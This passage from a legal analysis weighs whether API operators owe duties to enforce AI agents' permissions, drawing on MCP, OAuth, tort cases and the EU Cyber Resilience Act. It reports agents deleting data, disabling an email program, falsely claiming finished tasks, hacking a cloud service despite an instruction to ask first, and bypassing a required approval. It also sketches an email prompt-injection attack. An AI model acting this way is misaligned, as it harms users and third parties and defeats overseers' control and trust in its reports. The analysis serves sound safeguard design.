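Payment law can impose heavy duties on operators partly because there are relatively few of them. Banks need a licence, must hold capital and are supervised by regulators. But anyone can offer an API, including a volunteer with no money to pay a judgment.

Banks also earn fees that help cover the losses. The Federal Reserve's 2011 cap on large banks' debit card fees included 0.05% of each payment to cover fraud losses. That is $2 on a $4,000 payment, enough to cover the full loss of one such payment in every 2,000. Railway's charges include no comparable amount for the risk to a customer's data.

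The size of the loss is also easier to predict for a payment than for an API call that deletes a database, which might do no harm or destroy the customer's business. A bank that wrongly pays out $4,000 usually has to refund $4,000, perhaps with interest, and Article 4A generally excludes compensation for further losses unless the bank agreed to it in writing. The planned EU Regulation applies a similar limit to companies that only supply technology. If they fail to support strong authentication, they owe compensation in proportion to their failure, up to the amount of the payment.

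Banks can often reverse a card payment, or at least credit the customer while they investigate. Wires and instant transfers are harder to reverse because the money may be gone within minutes, so the checks before payment matter more. CBA warns that agents may move to new payment systems with fewer consumer protections. Whether an action taken through an ordinary API can be reversed depends on what the operator has built.

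Finally, every payment order contains an amount and a payee, so a bank can compare a $4,000 payment with a $500 limit without knowing what the payment is for. A request to delete a storage volume contains no such common measure of the harm it could do. This is one reason the payment rules would need to be adapted before they could be applied to other APIs.

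## Whether tool operators could owe a duty to enforce agent permissions

Banks must check whether a customer authorised a payment, but no comparable statute in the US or the EU covers the operators of ordinary APIs. A victim would have to persuade a court that an operator's general duties already include enforcing limits on agents. The court's answer would depend on what the operator should have done, because offering customers access tokens with narrower permissions is a much smaller burden than working out what an agent's principal wanted.

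### Six possible duties

The duties below run from the least to the most demanding, with the storage company from the wedding folder case as the example.

| Duty | What the storage company would do | Is it technically possible? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offer narrow scopes | Offer a token that can read files but not delete them | Yes |
| Make them the default | Issue that token unless the customer asks for more | Yes |
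| Require confirmation of irreversible acts | Email the account holder before erasing a folder for good | Yes, if the message reaches a human |
| Identify agents as agents | Distinguish an agent's call from a person's or a script's | Only if the agent software cooperates |
| Keep logs | Record each call, its token and its result | Yes, for its own part of the chain |
| Judge whether a request fits what the principal wanted | Refuse to delete plans for weddings that have not happened yet | Rarely |

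Only the last duty requires the company to understand its customer's purpose. It can offer a read-only token, for example, without knowing what the customer will use it for. A delay before permanent deletion, like the one Railway introduced, does much the same job as a confirmation and is less trouble for customers who run scripts.

### What the technical standards allow

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the obvious candidate for a common standard. Developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). But the protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specification makes authorisation optional, so a server can follow the protocol and still accept calls from anyone.

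A server that uses authorisation must check that each token is meant for that server. If a call exceeds the token's scope, the server should refuse it and name the missing permission, and the agent software should then ask the user to grant it. With a read-only token, the wedding planner's agent could not have deleted "clients-2025" until someone at the firm had approved the extra permission. The server can also decide which permission to require based on the details of the call, so the storage company could require a special permission for any folder changed in the past month.

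The rules on defaults are weaker. Agent software should request only the permissions it needs, but if the server doesn't specify which those are, the software requests every permission on the server's published list. That list is supposed to be minimal. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls it a common mistake to publish all possible permissions or to use catch-all scopes such as "full-access". An operator that does both can end up giving every agent complete access without breaking any mandatory rule.

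The MCP specification builds on OAuth standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical rules. An ordinary OAuth scope is a short label, such as "delete files", that doesn't specify which files. A 2023 IETF standard, Rich Authorization Requests, allows much more detail, such as a payment of €123.50 to a named merchant. A storage company could use it to issue a token that permits deleting only one particular folder. Under another IETF standard, Token Exchange, a token can identify both the user and the software acting for her, which would help operators recognise agents. The MCP specification lists neither standard.

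The Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, but it doesn't require any particular way of asking for confirmation. A server can pause a call and request more information (Model Context Protocol 2026, list of changes). An operator can also label a tool as destructive, which can trigger a confirmation step in the agent software (Model Context Protocol 2026, blog post). The protocol's developers still list how such labels relate to human approval as an open question.

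All these confirmations pass through the agent software, so the agent might answer them itself. As in the PocketOS case, a separate channel such as email would be more reliable, provided the agent doesn't control the inbox.

The US standards agency NIST may eventually offer more specific guidance. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft plan for work on how agents prove who they are and what they may do. The plan is for a demonstration project using commercial technology, which should lead to a practical guide (Hogan Lovells, *Shaping the future of AI security*). The draft drew over 600 formal responses, according to the announcement of a November talk on NIST's next steps (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).

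Better tokens would still leave some legal questions open. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that current protocols can show an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that person had the right to grant the authority. They have a reason to stress this gap, because they propose a registry that ties each agent to a legal person, but they are right that a valid token doesn't answer either question.

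### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described an accident at a company that rented out computer time. One of its programs had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user told the program to save output to a file in that directory, which happened to hold the company's billing records. The user didn't have permission to change the records, but the program did, so it overwrote them. Hardy called the program a "confused deputy" because it used one party's authority to carry out another's wishes.

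AI agents are prone to the same problem. Suppose an accountant's agent can read her firm's payroll file, and a stranger who can't read it sends her an email with hidden text telling the agent to forward the file. The file service receives a valid request, and nothing in it shows that the instruction came from a stranger. Narrower permissions would prevent this if the agent only needed invoices, but not if the accountant's task involved the payroll.

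The MCP guidance describes a version of the confused deputy problem in which the operator's own server is the deputy. Some MCP servers pass requests on to another company's API and use a single shared identity for all their users' software. Once a user has approved that identity, the other company's login page may save the approval and skip that step in future. An attacker can then register a program with the MCP server and send the user a link that, if clicked, gives the attacker access to her account without a new approval. Such servers must therefore ask for consent separately for each program. An operator that left out this step could hardly use Railway's defence that it had merely honoured a valid request, since its own design would have let the attacker in.

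In the PocketOS incident, the agent found more authority than its task required. It was not a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because nobody else was giving it instructions.

### How common weak permissions are

The security company Knostic searched the internet for MCP servers in 2025 and found 1,862. It checked 119 of them by hand, and all 119 showed their list of tools without requiring a credential. Some may have offered only harmless public information, and a server that shows its tools without a credential may still require one to run them.

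Astrix, another security company, examined the code of about 5,200 open-source MCP servers in the same year. It found that 88% needed a credential, but 53% relied on long-lived static keys and only 8.5% used OAuth. A static key can still have narrow permissions, and some of these projects may have had no users, so the figures don't measure how many tokens in use grant too much access. Both companies sell security products, and both studies predate the July 2026 specification.

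The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026), official guidance from the US intelligence agency that also advises on computer security, warns that many implementations omit authentication entirely and many keep few or no logs. It gives no figures. It also describes how users gave GitHub's MCP server access to all their code, private and public, so a malicious tool could copy private code into a public project.

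*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents with broad access misbehave. The agents had email accounts and could run any command on their own isolated machines. Some obeyed people who were not their owners, and some took destructive actions. One agent that was supposed to keep a secret had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email program instead. Several agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished.

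The researchers selected eleven cases and did not measure how often such failures occur. Still, the disabled email program suggests that operators should offer precise tools as well as forbidding dangerous ones. The false reports are also a good reason for operators to keep their own logs.

### US negligence law

The general duty of care for risks of physical harm could apply to operators as well as deployers. In Ruth Adler's case, the kiln company's system carried out the restart, so a court could well find that the company owed her a duty. The storage company also carried out the deletion itself, but the economic loss rule is a bigger obstacle in that case because courts disagree about whether lost data is damaged property.

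A tool operator would argue that the danger came from someone else's agent. US law generally imposes no duty to protect people from others' conduct unless the defendant helped create the risk or has a special relationship with either the victim or the person who caused the harm. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a family sued Apple after a driver using its FaceTime video-calling app hit their car and killed their daughter. Apple had patented a way to lock such functions while someone is driving but had not built it into the phone. A California appeals court held that Apple owed the family no duty.

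That ruling seriously weakens the argument that an operator must add every safeguard it could build. But FaceTime didn't steer the car, whereas the storage company's API does delete the folder. California law also treats companies more strictly if they encourage the dangerous conduct. In *Weirum v. RKO* (1975), the state's supreme court held a radio station liable for a contest in which teenagers raced to find a disc jockey and forced another driver off the road. An operator that advertises its API to users of agents but offers only full-access tokens has arguably encouraged a danger too.

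Negligent entrustment is a narrower basis for a duty. It applies to someone who supplies a thing to a person they know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. In *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016), Missouri's supreme court let a mother sue a gun shop that had sold her mentally ill daughter a gun after the mother begged it not to. The daughter had used the gun to kill her father. An API operator doesn't hand over an object, and it rarely has such a clear warning about a particular agent. The rule fits the deployer better, since the deployer chose to give the agent access.

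An operator can also take on a duty voluntarily. Someone who undertakes to protect others must do so with reasonable care, at least if the victim relied on the protection or the failure increased the danger. Suppose Railway lets a customer forbid deletions through its Guardrails feature, and the API deletes a volume anyway. The customer has a much better claim than PocketOS had, although the claim is mainly in contract and the usual liability caps may limit it. An awkward side effect of this rule is that an operator that offers no safeguards takes on no such duty.

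Data-breach cases show how far courts might extend a duty of care to purely financial losses. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that an employer had to take reasonable care to protect the data it had collected from 62,000 current and former employees, and that the economic loss rule didn't bar their claim. Georgia's supreme court disagreed in 2019, finding no general duty to protect such information after a state agency accidentally emailed a spreadsheet with details of more than 4,000 people to about 1,000 recipients. A company whose API lets an agent export customers' records might therefore owe a duty to protect them in some states but not others.

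### The T.J. Hooper and technical standards

Even if an operator owes a duty of care, it might argue that it followed common industry practice. A writer at The Daily WTF, for example, had seen few cloud providers whose APIs ask for confirmation.

A company can be negligent even when it follows common practice in its industry, and the case usually cited for this is *The T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges up the US East Coast when a storm sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their masters missed the weather reports that led other tugs to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court held the owner liable in 1932 because suitable radios were cheap and reasonably reliable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new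 and available devices".

Narrow tokens and deletion delays resemble the radios in *The T.J. Hooper*, since companies already use both and they cost little. A filter that guesses what an agent's principal wanted is not comparable, because it would often be wrong. The tugs' owner already owed a duty to the owners of the barges and their cargo, so the only question was what reasonable care required. A claimant can therefore use the case to help show that an operator was careless, but not to establish that the operator owed her a duty.

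US courts often admit voluntary technical standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires, although following or breaking one is not decisive. An operator that accepted tokens meant for another service would have broken a mandatory MCP rule, which would count against it in court. Ignoring the advice on catch-all scopes would be weaker evidence of carelessness but still useful to a claimant, as would ignoring the NSA's recommendation to log every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved.

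Standards can also protect operators. A company that runs an MCP server without authorisation can truthfully say that the protocol allows it, but by Hand's reasoning, a court could still find the company careless if the server can delete customers' data.

### Enforcement by the FTC

The FTC can treat weak security as an unfair practice if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs the benefits. In 2015, a federal appeals court confirmed this power in a case against the hotel chain Wyndham, after hackers had stolen payment details from its systems three times.

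The FTC's 2023 case against Ring, a maker of home security cameras, is closer to the problem of excessive permissions. The agency alleged that Ring had given every employee, and hundreds of contractors, access to all customers' videos whether or not they needed it. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million. A tool operator similarly fails to limit access if it issues a token that can delete everything when the customer only needs to change a web address, though in this case the customer chose to give the token to an agent.

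An FTC order has to be specific. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an order against the medical laboratory LabMD because it required reasonable security without defining it. An order to offer a read-only token would meet this standard, but an order to stop agents from doing what users don't want probably would not.

States can bring similar cases. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over incidents including the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Blycha and colleagues. The state alleged that the company had tested powerful models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. A tool operator could also be accused of misleading the public if it advertised its API as safe for agents when every token gave full access.

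### The Cyber Resilience Act and European duties of care

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 comes closest to a statutory duty. It sets security requirements for software and hardware that connect to other devices or networks. Manufacturers have had to report serious incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, but most of the requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Products on the market before then are exempt from those requirements unless someone substantially modifies them.

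Based on an assessment of the product's risks, the manufacturer must provide the following where applicable:

- a secure default configuration
- protection from unauthorised access, for example through authentication and access management
- protection of data and commands against changes that the user has not authorised
- records of relevant activity, including access to data and changes to it, which the user can switch off

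The requirement about unauthorised changes probably does not create a duty to enforce agent permissions. If an agent misreads an instruction and deletes a folder, its user could argue that she never authorised the change. The storage company would reply that she authorised everything the token allowed. The company has the better argument, because the Act is about cybersecurity and the requirement seems meant to prevent tampering, not misunderstandings between a user and her own agent. The rules on defaults and access management are a firmer basis for requiring narrow token scopes.

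Many APIs will fall outside the Act because it doesn't cover standalone cloud services. It does cover remote processing that a manufacturer designed and that its product needs for one of its functions. The Product Liability Directive has a similar test for related services. The storage company's API is covered if the company sells a desktop app that depends on it, but probably not if customers use only a website and the API. Medium-sized and large cloud companies must then follow another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, which requires access control but leaves more of the details to the company.

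Authorities can fine a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover for breaching the main requirements. The Act does not entitle victims to damages, but a consumer could use a breach to support a product liability claim. A business would have to base its claim on national law.

In Germany, anyone who creates a source of danger must take reasonable precautions to protect other people's health and property. It is again unclear whether data counts as property. A court in Karlsruhe decided in 1995 that destroying computer data damaged the owner's storage disk. That reasoning is hard to apply to cloud customers, who don't own the disks.

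Dutch law may be more helpful to victims. In a 1965 case, a deliveryman left a cellar hatch open in an Amsterdam café, and a customer on his way to the toilet fell in. The Dutch Supreme Court held that the deliveryman should have allowed for customers who don't look where they are going. Courts have since asked how likely such carelessness is, how likely and serious an accident would be, and how much trouble a precaution would cause. All of these factors count against an operator that offers immediate, permanent deletion through an API once it knows that agents make mistakes. Dutch law also has no general rule against recovering pure economic loss, though the victim must show that the duty protects people like her against this kind of loss.

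### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The law professor Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to make the party that can avoid an accident most cheaply pay for the damage. The economist Steven Shavell later analysed accidents that several parties can help prevent. In such cases, each party needs a reason to take every precaution that saves more than it costs.

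Suppose an API operator has 100,000 customers, and agents delete the wrong data 20 times a year, causing an average loss of $50,000 each time. The total loss is $1 million a year.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Losses prevented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The operator delays all deletions by 48 hours | $60,000 | $900,000 |
| The agent's builder also adds a confirmation step | $30,000 | $50,000 of the remaining $100,000 |
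| Every customer also keeps a separate backup | $10 million | At most the remaining $50,000 |

The operator can prevent most of the loss at the lowest cost. The builder should also add a confirmation step, because it saves more than it costs. Backups for every customer would be a waste at $100 each, but a customer whose data is worth $20 million should still make one. Even with the other precautions, that customer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing the data each year, an expected loss of $200.

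The liability rule affects whether the builder adds the confirmation step. If the operator and the builder were strictly liable and split every loss equally, the step would save the builder only $25,000, so it wouldn't spend $30,000 on it. Under negligence law, a builder that left out the step would owe the full $50,000 that the step would have prevented, so it would spend the $30,000. This assumes that courts can identify the right precautions and determine what each would have prevented, which is difficult. Even so, the builder's incentive under negligence law is a good reason not to place the whole duty on the operator.

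The result is different for a harmful email. Suppose an architecture practice asks its agent to send new drawings to a joiner who is bidding for a job. The agent attaches a spreadsheet with a rival joiner's confidential prices, and the rival loses a $70,000 contract. To the email service, this is an ordinary message to an address the practice has used before.

To stop it, the service would have to screen the content of everyone's email. If 100 out of 10 million messages were harmful in this way, a filter that caught 90% of them and wrongly stopped 1% of the rest would stop 90 harmful messages and about 100,000 harmless ones. EU privacy rules also restrict how far an email provider may analyse messages without consent. In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act would probably protect the service, because it blocks most claims that treat an online service as the publisher of its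 users' content.

The agent's builder can display an email's recipient and attachments before the agent sends it, and the practice can keep price lists where the agent can't read them. Both can prevent the damage at lower cost than the email service can. It seems reasonable to ask the email service, at most, to offer a token that lets an agent write drafts but not send them.

### Objections to a duty

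Operators can fairly object to a duty to judge intent, because they don't know what their customers want. That objection hardly applies to the weaker duties, since the storage company can keep deleted folders for two days without knowing whether its customer wanted them deleted.

A duty to enforce agent permissions could also lead operators to block useful agents as a precaution, especially competitors' agents. This is a real risk if liability depends on whether the operator admitted the agent. Some platforms may soon be legally required to admit agents. The risk is smaller if liability depends on features such as narrowly scoped access tokens, which make agents safer to admit.

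Some tool operators are very small, and according to the NSA, many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers. A volunteer can't run an approval system around the clock, and the Cyber Resilience Act largely exempts non-commercial open-source developers for this reason. But small companies can buy ready-made login and permission software, and once it is in place, limiting an agent's default permissions adds little burden. A company that charges for an API that can delete a business's records shouldn't escape every duty just because it is small.

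Finally, deployers might become careless if someone else had to pay for the damage. Courts can limit this by reducing a careless deployer's compensation, as they might have done with PocketOS. That wouldn't deter carelessness by a deployer whose agent mainly endangers strangers, so such a deployer should remain liable to them alongside the operator.

### How Singapore approached the question

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a paper from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, reports the discussions of a working group of more than twenty people, mostly lawyers and academics. Staff of Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part. The group considered negligence under Singapore law, where a duty of care depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the parties' relationship was close enough and whether policy reasons count against imposing one.

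In its main example, Alice tells her agent to book a popular class that opens at midnight. The agent needs her card details, but the cloud service that stores them is down for maintenance. Alice has told the agent to ask her before any high-impact action. But the agent reasons that she is asleep and the class may fill up, so it hacks into the cloud service, disrupting it and exposing other customers' documents.

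Two companies in this story resemble tool operators. One supplies the software the agent uses to control a web browser. The group noted that this software had not malfunctioned, since it correctly carried out the clicks the agent chose. Whether its supplier should have added safeguards might depend on the method of attack. If the agent had used a website already known to be harmful, for example, the supplier could have blocked it.

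The other is the cloud service, which the paper treats mainly as a victim. But the group asked whether companies should guard specifically against agents that use their systems. It thought this might depend on whether the company knew of such use or wanted it, and that more might be expected of companies as agents become more common. The distinction is sensible and would count against an operator like Railway, which had invited coding agents to use its platform.

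The paper's annex addresses permissions more directly, listing authorisation that gives agents more access than they need among the mistakes a tool provider could make. The annex is only a working document, and the paper doesn't conclude that such a mistake would make the tool provider liable. The group also doubted that the agent's provider had a close enough relationship with strangers to owe them a duty of care, since this could mean owing a duty to the whole world. A tool operator would raise the same objection.

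Alice's instruction to ask first was only text in a prompt, so the agent could ignore it. A group member described a real agent that bypassed a required approval because the head of engineering was off work. Both examples support placing at least some limits in the tool operator's system, where the agent can't reason its way past them.

### Which duties are likely

The assessments below cover ordinary commercial APIs and exclude the special rules for payments. "Likely" means that existing law already gives a claimant or an authority a good argument, whether or not a court has accepted it.

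| Duty | United States | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enforce limits that the operator itself has promised | Likely | Likely |
| Offer narrow scopes | Possible | Likely for products under the Cyber Resilience Act, otherwise possible |
| Make them the default | Possible | Likely for the same products, otherwise possible |
| Confirm or delay irreversible acts | Possible, more so where people or physical property are at risk | Possible |
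| Identify agents as agents | Remote without new legislation | Remote |
| Keep logs | Possible | Likely for products under the Cyber Resilience Act, otherwise possible |
| Judge whether a request fits what the principal wanted | Remote | Remote |

A specific warning could change the result in the last row. The operator would no longer have to guess what that agent's users want, like the shop with 300 complaints about one agent's orders. A court might then expect it to question the agent's next suspicious request, as Missouri's court was willing to expect of the gun shop. The operator would still owe no general duty to check other agents.

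In the US, the economic loss rule is a bigger obstacle to such a duty than any doubt about what reasonable care requires. If courts treated deleted data as damaged property, a duty to delay irreversible deletions could soon become likely, because the precaution costs little and Railway has already shown that it works. In the EU, the most important date is 11 December 2027, when makers of covered products will have to start justifying to the authorities why an unrestricted token is a secure default.
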